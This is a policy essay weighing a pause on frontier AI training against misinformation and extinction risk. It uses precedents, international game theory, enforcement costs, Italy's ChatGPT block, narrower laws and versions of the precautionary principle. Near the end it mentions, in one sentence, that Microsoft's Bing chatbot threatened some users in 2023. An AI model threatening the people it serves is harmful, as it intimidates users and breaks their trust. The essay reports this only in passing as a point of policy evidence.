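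One can also accept Aaronson's comparison but deny that it leads to an absurd conclusion. Printing contributed to bloodshed. Pamphlets spread the quarrels of the Reformation, and a printed manual on witches, the *Malleus Maleficarum*, helped spread the ideas behind trials in which courts executed tens of thousands of people. Someone in 1618, at the start of the Thirty Years' War, might reasonably have wished the press had arrived more slowly.

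But a pause would have been a poor remedy. Gutenberg printed his Bible in the 1450s, more than 60 years before the Reformation, so a short pause would have ended long before anyone knew what to prevent. A long one would have held back science and literacy too. The defences against bad printing mostly developed because people were printing things, and nobody could have designed some of them, such as reputable newspapers, in advance.

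Radio is an even weaker precedent for pausing. German governments largely kept the Nazis off the air before 1933, and the party took control of broadcasting only after Hitler became chancellor. The problem was who controlled the transmitters, and a halt to building more powerful ones would not have changed that. A pause on AI could likewise fail to stop a government or company from using a popular chatbot for propaganda, since its existing model might be good enough.

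Aaronson's fourth question has a better answer than he allowed. Hans Holander, another of Aaronson's readers, compared language models to unreliable aircraft approved for mass travel. People can be right to fear a machine because it is powerful enough to be widely used but too unreliable to be safe. Holander also cited the news site CNET, which used an automated tool to draft 77 articles and later found errors in 41 of them.

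Aaronson found such answers strained. If GPT could write propaganda that swayed elections, he said, that would be pretty impressive. And people who thought it was dangerous because it was stupid should expect it to get safer as it got smarter, all else being equal. He is right about deliberate propaganda, which works better when the model is more capable. But accidental errors may do more harm as a system improves, because people rely on it more. Suppose a chatbot gets 10% of its answers wrong, and users act on 20% of its answers without checking. About two in 100 answers then lead someone to act on a mistake. If a better version gets only 4% wrong but users act on 80% of its answers without checking, about three do.

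A pause might also give governments time to regulate AI. Hunt preferred 18 months to six because governments would have enough time to write serious rules, but not so much that they could put it off. The rules would only have to cover known dangers, since waiting to discover every unknown one would take forever. Hunt admitted that the United States government probably couldn't write such rules. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the non-profit AI Futures Project has proposed a much longer delay for a similar purpose, putting off superintelligence until 2040 so that the world is ready for it.

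R Street Institute's *Stop the AI Pause*, a reply to the 2023 letter, argues that much of the necessary law already exists. Consumer protection, civil rights law, product recalls and the courts can deal with problems that actually arise, and legislators can add to them as needed. This is a good answer for fraud, where a victim can go to the police or sue, but it is much less convincing for a slow loss of public knowledge, because no one person loses enough to bring a case.

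Other technologies have received exceptional treatment before. In 1974 biologists voluntarily stopped some experiments that combined genes from different organisms, and they resumed them within a few years under safety rules. They could name the experiments that worried them and laboratory precautions that would make the organisms less likely to escape. People who want a pause because of misinformation have no comparable condition for ending it. They would need to say which measure of public knowledge had to improve, and by how much, before training could resume.

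### Goertzel's criterion

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, opposed the 2023 letter in an opinion piece for Fox News. He argued that people should pause a technology if its downsides are "clear, certain, and imminent" and its upsides are "few or indistinct". He thought large language models met neither condition.

On Goertzel's criterion, misinformation from AI clearly does not justify a pause. The harm is imminent, since some of it has already happened, and it is clear enough how a forged video could deceive someone. But it is far from certain that the harm is grave, and there are more than a few upsides, since the same models help people write, program and check rumours.

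His case for the upsides was weaker than it looks. He expected superhuman AGI to cure cancer and end material poverty, but he also insisted that language models could never become AGI and that pausing research on them would not pause research on AGI. If so, a pause on language models would not have deprived the world of those benefits. His case that the threats were limited is also out of date. He said that language models could not construct long chains of reasoning, but in September 2026 Aaronson described OpenAI's 166-page solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics.

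The larger problem is that Goertzel's criterion would have allowed some terrible harms. When Yandell Henderson warned about leaded petrol in 1925, the harm was neither certain nor imminent, and the benefits were easy to see. The criterion would have allowed the fuel then and for decades afterwards, while the damage built up.

The criterion may not even cover the dangers that Goertzel regarded as direct, such as genetically engineered pathogens. Suppose a laboratory wants to make a virus more contagious. The work might help someone design a vaccine, but there is a 5% chance that the virus will escape and kill ten million people. The deaths are not certain and the benefit is not negligible, so the experiment could go ahead. The criterion ignores how bad the harm would be, so a 5% chance of ten million deaths counts the same as a 5% chance of a mild rash.

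## Whether a pause would reduce these harms, and what else might

A pause would leave existing models in use, so its main effect on misinformation would be to delay whatever better models would add. Some of its side effects could do more damage than the misinformation it prevented.

### What existing models would go on producing

Suppose people in one country publish 1,000 false AI-made videos in January, and the number grows by 5% a month as more people learn to use the tools. A company is training a better model that would come out in May and add 10% to the total. If the government imposes a six-month pause on 1 January, that model comes out in November instead.

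| Month | False videos without a pause | False videos with a six-month pause |
|---|---|---|
| January | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| April | 1,158 | 1,158 |
| May | 1,337 | 1,216 |
| August | 1,548 | 1,407 |
| October | 1,706 | 1,551 |
| November | 1,792 | 1,792 |
| December | 1,881 | 1,881 |

The pause changes nothing before May, because nobody would have had the new model by then. Over the whole year it prevents about 830 of the 17,080 videos, or 5%. This result depends heavily on how many more false videos people would have made with the new model. If the number would have doubled, the pause would halve output from May to October. Even a 10% increase is probably too high an estimate for written lies, but fake footage of one event from several angles might more than double.

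Existing models would also get better during a pause. Belrose (2023) points out in *AI pause will likely backfire* that a language model does better when it drafts many ideas, compares them and checks its own work, and that this becomes cheaper as chips improve. Hackenburg and colleagues made a small chatbot more persuasive in much the same way. Propagandists could use such methods more every year without training a large model.

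Some proposed pauses would exempt important sources of misinformation. Constantin (2026), in *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI*, reports that Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, wants an indefinite pause on the biggest training runs, with exceptions for narrow systems such as voice models. Companies could keep selling access to their existing models. The exceptions may make sense for his purposes, since his organisation is best known for warning about extinction, but cloned voices are behind some of the clearest cases of AI deception.

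A short halt by a single company does even less. Anthropic has put off the first stage of training its latest model from November 2026 to January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project modelled this six-week delay and estimated that it sets back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because the company's research continues during the delay.

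The case for a pause looks better in hindsight. Spending on AI campaign adverts rose sharply between 2024 and 2026, partly because video generators had improved. A three-year pause from 2023 that covered video generators might have prevented much of that increase. But the pause proposed in the 2023 letter was for only six months and might not have covered them.

A pause could also give people time to build defences, but six months is not long for that. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and the Act's labelling duties were not due to start until August 2026.

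### If other countries keep training

Belrose expected any realistic pause to leave out some major countries. The researchers who cared least about safety would go to work for laboratories in those countries, often remotely, and illegal laboratories in the pausing countries would rent computers abroad. Governments outside the pause would invest more in AI, hoping to get ahead during the pause.

A pause by only some countries would be especially limited against misinformation, because false content crosses borders easily. If only Canada paused, Canadians would still see videos made with American and Chinese models, and could download any model whose makers had published the weights. The countries that paused could also lose their lead in AI. ABC News reports Dario Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Amodei rejects a pause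 partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

The usual reply is that rivals can agree to stop together. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) argues that this may be easier than people think. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes only for himself, and his concern is loss of control. In his example, the risk of human extinction is 50% if a country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. A country whose rival is racing therefore has reason to race too. But if the rival is going slowly, racing would raise the risk from 10% to 50%, which is probably not worth it even for a country that wants to win. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, a situation in which each side wants to cooperate as long as it expects the other to.

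Misinformation doesn't give governments the same reason to hold back as the risk of extinction does. Suppose that a country gains 10 units of wealth if it keeps developing AI, and that its new models do 8 units of harm through misinformation in each of two countries. If the rival has stopped, the country gets 10 − 8 = 2 by continuing and 0 by stopping. If the rival has not stopped, the country gets 10 − 16 = −6 by continuing and −8 by stopping. So both countries continue and end up at −6, although both would have had 0 if they had stopped. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and an agreement to stop would need outside enforcement. A pause to prevent misinformation would therefore be harder to maintain than a pause to prevent extinction.

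In 2025 Scher and colleagues proposed an international agreement with provisions for enforcement. Governments would limit the size of training runs, prohibit some research, track AI chips and check how their owners used them. Carlsmith thinks controlling chips is promising because the best ones depend on a few suppliers, such as ASML and TSMC, and large data centres use too much power to hide easily.

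Better algorithms are much harder to control, because they let people do more with fewer chips. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would take about four and a half years. Algorithms might improve more slowly during a pause, since researchers would have fewer chips for experiments, or faster if AI did more of the research. Carlsmith guesses that a large coalition could be reasonably confident of holding back dangerous development for at least a few years, but probably not for decades.

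A pause would also be politically difficult. *Push for AI regulation mounts* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Donald Trump resisted calls for a slowdown in September 2026 and harshly criticized Anthropic. Lifland wants the United States to pause first, to show China it is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China. This plan limits the damage if China refuses to agree, but the United States would still lose part of its lead while negotiating.

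### How a pause might end

In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (Barnett, 2023), Matthew Barnett worried that a pause might never end, and estimated a 10% to 50% chance that governments would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years with no fixed end date. People who feared for their jobs or disliked change could keep a pause going long after its original purpose had gone. One precedent is Germany's suspension of part of its nuclear programme after the Fukushima accident in March 2011. It was meant to last three months but became part of a plan to abandon nuclear power, and the last German reactors closed in 2023.

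Barnett's examples also include pauses that ended, such as the biologists' moratorium of 1974 and an American one on risky virus research that began in 2014. But Barnett thought AI companies might need decades to prove that a new system was safe. A pause meant to last until misinformation was under control could be even harder to end, because people lied long before AI and will go on lying, so politicians could always cite a recent hoax as a reason to continue.

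Legislators could reduce this danger by writing an end date into the law, so that extending the pause would take a new vote. Carlsmith would rather avoid a single long stop and have developers meet a safety standard at each new level of capability, with an official body approving the next step once they had. He also warns against demanding near-certainty before development resumes, since waiting has risks of its own. This approach suits dangers that evaluators can test for before a model is released, but it is less useful for a loss of public trust, which depends on what millions of people do with the model afterwards.

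Belrose worried more about a rush when the pause ended. Most proposals for a pause did not cover chip design, and the computing power people could buy for a given price had been doubling every 2.5 years. At that rate, companies coming out of a ten-year pause could suddenly use 16 times as much computing power for the same money. For misinformation, a sudden jump would be worse than the same progress spread over a decade, because people learn to recognise new kinds of fakes by seeing them.

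This effect is small for a short pause. At the same rate, a six-month pause would increase what a company could buy by about 15%, and a two-year pause by about 74%. After a longer pause, governments could raise the limit on training runs gradually. Belrose doubted that politicians would be that careful, and Barnett thought that fear of a sudden jump might itself persuade them to keep extending the pause.

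### The monitoring a pause needs

Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, said on a panel with Hendrycks in November that enforcing Hendrycks's pause would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". Barnett had made the argument in more detail, calculating that training a human-level system might eventually take only about as much computation as $1 million could buy in 2023. The price of computation has halved every two to three years since 1945, so even if an international ban made hardware ten times as expensive, progress could cancel the increase within about a decade. Many small groups would then be able to train such systems in secret. Stopping them, and stopping researchers from publishing useful ideas, could require something like a global police state.

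Hodak's description fits a decades-long ban much better than a few years' halt to the largest training runs. Those runs need huge buildings and enormous amounts of electricity, and inspectors could visit the sites much as they visit nuclear plants. Inspection might still fail. Carlsmith notes that the Soviet Union ran a vast secret biological weapons programme after signing a treaty against such weapons, partly because the treaty had no effective means of verification. Carlsmith also accepts that searching for secret research on algorithms would take much scarier surveillance than tracking chips.

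A pause would be even harder to enforce against misinformation, because producing it doesn't take a frontier model. Even a small model on an ordinary computer can be persuasive after some inexpensive training, and inspecting data centres would not stop a propagandist from running one on a laptop. A government that wanted to stop misinformation by controlling models would have to search private computers. People who thought officials were watching them would then share less of what they knew, which could do the same damage to public knowledge as misinformation.

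### Benefits delayed

If AI would speed up cures for disease or make people much richer, a pause would delay those benefits for everyone. Barnett objects to dismissing this harm for the sake of people who might live millions of years from now, because it would fall on people alive today. Carlsmith gives future people much more weight, but agrees that delay does real harm even if a pause works perfectly.

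Hendrycks's version of a pause would keep some of the benefits, since it exempts narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. He also said that the leading laboratories other than Google put few people on healthcare because their revenue comes from coding. That weakens the claim that a pause would delay cures, though a general model good at coding may also help biologists. People would keep the chatbots that already talk some believers out of conspiracy theories, but would have to wait for better ones.

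### Italy's month without ChatGPT

Italy temporarily blocked ChatGPT in 2023 over privacy, not misinformation. At the end of March, the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. According to TechRadar's *VPN downloads skyrocket following Italy ChatGPT ban*, the company complied with a basic geoblock, which turned away visitors with Italian internet addresses. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, after OpenAI said it had met the regulator's conditions, Fortune (2023) reported.

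Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, measured the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries who used GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. To separate the effect of Italy's ChatGPT block from that of events such as holidays, they compared the change in Italian output with the change elsewhere over the same days. By this measure, Italian output fell by around 50% in the first two business days of the block and then recovered.

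The programmers seem to have lost time finding ways around the block. Kreitmeir and Raschky found a significant rise in the use of tools for evading censorship, such as Tor, which hides where a user is. Virtual private networks (VPNs) do something similar by sending traffic through another country. Bocconi University mentions reports that Italian VPN downloads rose by 400%, but that figure came from a company that sells VPNs.

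A later study by the same economists, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), used daily data on more than 36,000 GitHub users. It found that for a short time after the block, less experienced programmers in Italy produced more and better code, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The 50% fall is therefore a poor guide to what people in general would lose without a chatbot.

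Neither study measured false content, so we can't tell from the block whether Italians were better informed that month. The most important difference from a pause is that Italy took away a tool people were already using, whereas a halt to training would leave that tool in place and prevent the next one. Programmers therefore would not suffer the same sudden disruption. A pause would also be harder to evade, because a person can get around a geoblock in minutes, but a company needs thousands of chips to train a frontier model. Italy's experience is better evidence about proposals to ban particular chatbots than about a pause.

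### Narrower measures

The European Union relies partly on labels. Under Article 50 of its AI Act, companies that make AI generators must mark the output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. Anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake must disclose this, though the duty is lighter for obvious satire and art. AI-written text published to inform the public about matters of public interest also needs a label, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving generators already on the market more time to add the machine-readable marks.

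Labels work best on content from people who aren't trying to deceive anyone, because people who are can remove them, as the Brennan Center's testers did. Accurate labels can also make viewers doubt real videos, and digital signatures can make genuine unsigned recordings look suspicious.

California tried to forbid deceptive election content directly, with two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2024. AB 2839 banned knowingly distributing certain deceptive material about candidates and elections, and AB 2655 required large platforms to remove or label it. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign video, sued. Federal judge John Mendez blocked most of AB 2839 in October 2024 and struck down both laws in August 2025. He held that AB 2839 violated the First Amendment and that AB 2655 conflicted with a federal law that protects platforms from liability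 for what their users post.

Laws against fraud and impersonation are easier to justify because they target a particular deception and don't require anyone to judge a political argument. In January 2024, before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in a cloned version of Joe Biden's voice telling them to save their vote for November. The Federal Communications Commission fined Steve Kramer, the consultant responsible, $6 million. A jury acquitted him of criminal charges in 2025, even though he had admitted he was behind the call and there was a recording and a list of phone numbers.

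Liability makes whoever provides a faulty system pay for the damage. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misled about bereavement fares, rejecting the airline's argument that it was not responsible for what the chatbot told people. Liability does much less to address harms that are spread across many people.

Platforms can reduce how many people see false content, which matters more than how much of it exists. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks they pose to elections and public debate. Governments can also restrict particular uses of AI. Since 2019, California has prohibited people from using undisclosed bots to influence a vote. Disclosure may not make bots less persuasive, because participants in the large persuasion experiments of 2025 knew they were talking to an AI and changed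 their minds anyway. It would do more against fake consensus, because readers would be less likely to mistake 30 accounts labeled as bots for 30 citizens.

| Measure | Target | Evidence of effect | Cost | Risk to free speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels and provenance marks | Fakes that viewers take for real, and doubts about real recordings | Mixed: people can remove labels, and labels can increase doubt about real videos | Low for large companies, higher for small ones | Low to moderate; anonymous sources may suffer |
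| Rules on election deepfakes | Forged words and acts of candidates | Little; voters' choices seem to have changed little with or without them | Low, apart from lawsuits | High if they cover satire or opinion |
| Platform duties | How far false content spreads | Plausible, because reach limits most campaigns | High for platforms | Moderate to high; platforms may remove too much |
| Fraud and impersonation law | Scams, cloned voices and false voting instructions | Penalties in particular cases, but unclear deterrence | Mainly investigation | Low |
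| Liability | Errors that cause a provable loss | Compensation in individual cases | Moderate; may discourage useful services | Low to moderate |
| Limits on particular uses | Hidden bots, or chatbots tuned to persuade voters | Little direct evidence | Low to moderate | Moderate; campaigning is protected speech |
| Pause on frontier training | Abilities of future models | None so far; probably small for text and larger for agents | High | Low for published speech, higher for research |

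Several of these measures suit the misinformation people already experience better than a pause does. They apply to existing models, and a legislature can repeal one without disturbing the rest. They can also work in a single country, at least against people and companies its laws can reach. But the evidence that they work is thin, and none of them would obviously stop a slow loss of trust in real recordings or bring back a local newspaper. A pause has a clearer advantage against agents that might befriend and mislead large numbers of people, because the models might already be on thousands of private computers by the time a regulator noticed the harm.

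### The power to decide what is false

Some governments have used laws against misinformation to punish their critics. Malaysia passed an Anti-Fake News Act in April 2018, with sentences of up to six years in prison. Within weeks, the police were investigating the opposition leader, Mahathir Mohamad, for saying that someone had sabotaged his plane. He won the election a few days later, and parliament voted the following year to repeal the law. Singapore passed a law in 2019 that lets ministers order people to publish corrections, and opposition politicians were among the first to receive these orders.

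This danger is a point in favour of a pause. An official who limits the size of training runs doesn't need to decide whether a claim about a candidate is true, and the limit applies equally to models that would praise the government and those that would criticise it.

The advantage shrinks if an agency has to approve each new model before development can continue. Since August 2023, China has required public AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and avoid false information. An agency in a democracy could put similar pressure on companies less openly, for example by delaying approval for a chatbot that gave embarrassing answers about a minister. It would have more room to do this if its legal duties included preventing misinformation than if it could consider only a narrower question, such as whether the model helped people make weapons.

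Legislators can limit the abuse by defining the offence narrowly and letting courts rather than ministers decide who has committed it. A rule against telling voters the wrong polling date is much safer than a rule against misleading them about a candidate, because anyone can look up the date.

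## The precautionary principle and the burden of proof

The precautionary principle is a family of rules that permit or require action against a threat before anyone has proved the harm. A government that waits for proof that AI is damaging public knowledge may wait too long, as governments did with leaded petrol, but if it acts without proof, it may give up a useful technology for nothing. The rules differ so much that someone can accept one and reasonably reject another.

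### Weak and strong forms

The best-known version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Governments may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures when damage might be serious or irreversible. This is a weak form of the principle because it rules out one reason for inaction but doesn't specify which measures to take.

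The strong form of the precautionary principle forbids a risky activity until someone has shown that it is safe. *New Technologies, Common Sense and the Paradoxical Precautionary Principle* (Clarke, 2009) quotes a 1994 conference declaration on protecting the seas, under which "even a small amount of doubt" about safety is enough to stop an activity with a sufficiently serious worst case.

Every version of the precautionary principle has three parts: a threat, a level of evidence and a response. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Daniel Steel calls these parts a "tripod" and argues that people should adjust them to fit each case.

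| Version | Threat | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio Declaration, 1992 | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | Less than full certainty is enough | Don't postpone cost-effective measures |
| Wingspread Statement, 1998 | Harm to health or the environment | Cause and effect may be partly unproven | Take precautions; whoever proposes the activity bears the burden of proof |
| Seas conference, 1994 | A serious enough worst case | A small doubt about safety | Stop the activity |

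The Wingspread Statement came from a meeting of about 35 scientists, lawyers, officials and environmentalists. Clarke points out that its strength depends on what counts as meeting the burden of proof. If a company only has to show that the likely benefits outweigh the likely costs, the rule amounts to ordinary cost-benefit analysis. If it has to show that there is no risk of serious harm, hardly anything could pass.

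The weak form of the precautionary principle is a good reason not to wait for complete proof before acting on misinformation. But it supports fraud laws and platform duties at least as well as a pause, and because it calls for "cost-effective" measures, someone still has to compare these options. The 2023 letter and the 2025 statement are closer to the strong form, because their signatories wanted assurance of safety before development went ahead.

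### A rule that forbids everything

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) objects in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that the strong form of the principle "leads in no direction at all". Every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk, so a government that applied the rule consistently would have to reject them all.

Suppose a government may not choose any policy that could seriously damage public knowledge until someone shows that the policy is safe. It can't let companies train better models, because these might deceive voters. It can't order a pause, because this might delay chatbots that would talk people out of false beliefs. It can't compromise by requiring labels either, because viewers might then doubt genuine recordings that lack them. Applied to extinction, the same rule blocks both training and pausing. A new model might kill everyone, but a pause might hand the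 lead to a less careful country, whose model might do the same.

Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they consider only some of the risks. They mind losing what they have more than missing a gain, and they worry most about dangers that come easily to mind. Someone who has just seen a deepfake of a candidate will probably think about the next deepfake, not about a parent whom a better chatbot would have persuaded to vaccinate a child. These biases can also favor AI, because a minister can picture a factory moving abroad more easily than a slow decline in public knowledge.

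Some defenders of the principle reply that doing harm is worse than failing to do good, so a government should worry more about the harm a technology does than about the benefits a ban would prevent. Steel rejects this reply because passing a regulation is also an action, and the government is responsible for any harm that results. Others would apply the principle only to threats supported by a minimum level of evidence. This excludes far-fetched threats, but the contradiction remains whenever the dangers of the precaution meet the same standard.

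### Steel's two tests

Steel's own solution is to require that a precaution be proportionate to the threat, and he defines proportionality by two tests, consistency and efficiency. A precaution is consistent if the version of the principle that justifies it does not also rule it out. Efficiency means choosing the least costly of the consistent precautions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* explains that Steel would find a suitable version by deciding what level of safety to aim for, then requiring as little evidence as possible without running into a contradiction.

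A first attempt at a precautionary principle for misinformation might be: "If there is some evidence that an activity could seriously damage public knowledge, stop it." This rule would prohibit training better chatbots, but it might also prohibit a strictly enforced pause, because of the surveillance a pause would need. Requiring strong evidence of serious damage would remove this contradiction, but also the case for a pause, because nobody has strong evidence that the next model will do serious damage.

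A short halt that affected only the largest data centres would involve much less surveillance and might pass the consistency test. It would probably fail the efficiency test, because there are less burdensome measures, such as limits on chatbots that campaigns have tuned to persuade voters. It might pass that test if the threat is future agents that befriend people in order to mislead them.

For extinction, the rule might be to stop any activity that could credibly kill everyone. Whether a pause passes the consistency test depends on its design. If one country paused alone and less careful developers took the lead, the pause itself could credibly lead to disaster. An agreement among all the leading countries, with inspections, would largely avoid this problem. It would also do well on efficiency unless some less burdensome safeguard, such as Carlsmith's step-by-step safety standards, protected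 people equally well.

### The best worst case

Stephen Gardiner (2004), a philosopher who writes about climate change, bases a narrower version of the precautionary principle on a rule called maximin, which is to choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Maximin is plainly too cautious as a general rule. If one investment will pay £7 or £6 and another will pay £15 or £5, someone following it would choose the first, giving up a possible £15 to avoid receiving £1 less in the worst case.

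Gardiner would therefore use maximin only under special conditions, which he adapted from the political philosopher John Rawls. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four such conditions from Gardiner's later work. The table applies them to misinformation, human extinction and epistemic degradation (the lasting loss of a society's ability to find out what is true).

| Condition | Misinformation | Epistemic degradation | Human extinction |
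|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has reliable probabilities | Only partly met: experiments and elections give rough limits | Met | Met |
| People care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees | Not met | Probably not met | Disputed |
| The other options could have unacceptable outcomes | Seldom met | Met if the loss is severe and permanent | Met |
| The threat is realistic | Met | Met for some decline, unclear for collapse | Disputed, but many researchers think so |

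The condition about gains is the hardest to apply. Gardiner argues that climate change might meet it, because stabilising emissions would cost about 2% of world production. He quotes the economist Thomas Schelling's calculation that, with such a loss, Americans' income would double by 2062 instead of 2060. If AI is delayed by two years, a patient who dies in 2061, a year before a cure arrives, loses far more than a little income. Such a delay might still seem tolerable beside extinction, but two years of medical progress is a great deal to give up if the pause is only meant to reduce misinformation.

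Surprisingly, maximin can also rule out a precaution that might fail. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in which a lake seems to be dying and the only treatment would harm animals that drink there. The treatment might save the lake, might be unnecessary, or might fail. The worst outcome with treatment is a dead lake and sick animals, while the worst outcome without it is only a dead lake. Maximin therefore requires leaving the lake untreated.

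A pause has the same structure. Let extinction count as a loss of 1,000 and the pause itself as a loss of 5.

| | The pause prevents extinction | AI was safe anyway | Extinction happens either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | −5 | −5 | −1,005 |
| Don't pause | −1,000 | 0 | −1,000 |

The worst case is −1,005 with a pause and −1,000 without one, so not pausing is the maximin choice. This is absurd, because it means giving up a chance of saving everyone to avoid a small extra loss in a world that is doomed anyway. Maximin is a useful guide to extinction risk only if the pause would reliably prevent extinction, which nobody can promise.

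A related rule, minimax regret, handles this case better. The rule is to choose the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the gap between what someone gets and the best they could have got in the same circumstances. The maximum regret from pausing is 5, the cost of an unnecessary pause. The maximum regret from not pausing is 995, the harm of extinction minus the cost of preventing it. The rule therefore favours pausing. More generally, if a pause costs C and might prevent a harm of H, the maximum regrets are C for pausing and H − C for not pausing, so the rule favours a pause whenever H is more than twice C.

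Extinction easily passes that test, even if the pause might fail, but misinformation may not. If a pause still does 5 units of harm and the false content it might prevent would do 8, the greatest regret is 5 for pausing and 3 for not pausing, so under this rule the government should not pause. A lasting loss of public knowledge might do 50 units of harm, and then the government should pause. But the rule ignores probabilities, so it would lead to the same pause even if the chance of such a loss were one in a billion. Hopster notes that philosophers therefore require a threat to be minimally plausible before anyone takes precautions against it, and that one of them calls this an "anti-paranoia requirement".

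Steel objects that Gardiner's conditions make the decision so easy that many other rules would give the same answer. Clarke thinks the conditions cover far fewer cases than advocates of strong precaution want. Both criticisms are fair, and the conditions don't cover misinformation.

### The ruin argument

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) would apply the strong form of the principle only to ruin, by which they mean harm that spreads through a whole system and cannot be undone. A gambler can keep playing after losing half his money, but not after losing all of it. Small risks of ruin also add up. Someone who takes a one-in-10,000 risk 10,000 times has about a 63% chance of ruin.

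Taleb and colleagues contrast nuclear power with genetically modified crops. They think a reactor accident can do terrible damage, but that the damage from small-scale nuclear power is local and understood well enough for ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Modified plants can spread and crossbreed with wild ones, after which nobody can separate them. Taleb and colleagues therefore want severe limits on the crops but not on small-scale nuclear power.

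Like genetically modified crops, false stories and downloaded models spread across borders, and nobody can recall them. But a country that believes a false story can later learn the truth, so the harm is not ruin. Taleb and colleagues warn against mistaking limited harm for ruin, and liken overreacting to performing dangerous surgery on a harmless growth.

Extinction is the clearest case of ruin. Under the ruin argument, a harm that lasts forever is infinitely bad, so no finite benefit could justify even a small chance of it. But Sunstein's problem returns if training a model and pausing both carry some chance of extinction. Both are then infinitely bad, and the argument gives no basis for choosing between them.

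Taleb and colleagues' partial answer is that removing a dangerous activity is usually safer than adding a new intervention to counter it. That favours halting the most dangerous training over, say, building a powerful AI to police the others. The argument gives less support to a pause lasting decades, since enforcing one might require a large new surveillance system with its own dangers.

The argument also depends on what counts as a genuine risk of ruin. Taleb and colleagues put modified crops in this category, though it is hard to spell out how a new strain of maize would lead to worldwide ruin. An equally speculative account of how a forged video might start a nuclear war could bring misinformation under the strong form as well. But keeping forged videos away from the people who control nuclear weapons would make more sense than stopping the training of chatbots.

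Epistemic degradation falls between misinformation and extinction. It could spread everywhere, and a society that could no longer notice its mistakes might not notice that it needed to recover. But countries have recovered from decades of censorship, partly because people elsewhere kept better records and went on arguing freely. If every country lost these abilities at once, there would be no such outside help, and the harm would be much closer to ruin, though nobody has shown that this is likely.

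Taleb and colleagues accept precaution outside cases of ruin, but there they would weigh it against other considerations. They say, for example, that there was a precautionary case against cigarettes long before the proof was complete. This reasoning supports acting early against epistemic degradation where action is cheap, such as by funding archives and local reporting, but it does not automatically justify a halt to AI development.

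### Who must prove what

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) that international law already obliges governments to act against the risk of extinction from AI, even though scientists disagree about how large that risk is. They rely on the precautionary principle and the right to life, so their argument would not extend to most misinformation. Their argument is also disputable because governments disagree about the principle itself. Sunstein quotes an American official who called a universal precautionary principle "mythical".

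Even governments that accept a duty to act must decide how much evidence to demand first. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, a review by a large group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma". AI changes faster than good evidence about its risks emerges. Governments that act early may adopt measures that don't work and are hard to replace, but those that wait may leave people unprotected.

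*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that demanding strong evidence before acting favours inaction, partly because AI companies control much of the evidence. Microsoft, for example, never published a report explaining why its Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023. Some harms are also harder to study, and researchers can test whether a chatbot insults people much more easily than they can find out how it affects a society. A good safety record can also mislead, as with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which completed nine missions before the launch that destroyed it.

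Casper and colleagues, like Kayser-Bril, see the tobacco companies' tactics in the debate over AI. They point out that a prominent article calling for evidence-based AI policy did not disclose that five of its 17 authors had ties to companies. This is a good reason to read the article carefully, but people with a financial interest can still be right that the evidence is weak.

People can draw opposite conclusions from the same lack of evidence. Casper and colleagues quote the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who say there is no past data from which to estimate the risk of advanced AI and who oppose drastic action based on guesses. Gardiner treats missing probabilities as one of the conditions for caution. Neither view follows from the missing data alone, because the right response also depends on how bad the worst case would be and how much people would give up to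 avoid it.

Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process regulation governs how they do it, like a requirement to print nutrition facts. They accept that weak evidence can justify postponing substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules quickly, because those rules produce the missing evidence. Their 15 proposals include registering frontier models, reporting serious incidents, protecting whistleblowers and monitoring how people use a model after release.

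This argument justifies requiring companies to share what they know, but not a pause, which is a substantive rule. For example, a chatbot company could count how many people ask it about voting and check a sample of the answers. Outside researchers currently have to guess at exposure from surveys.

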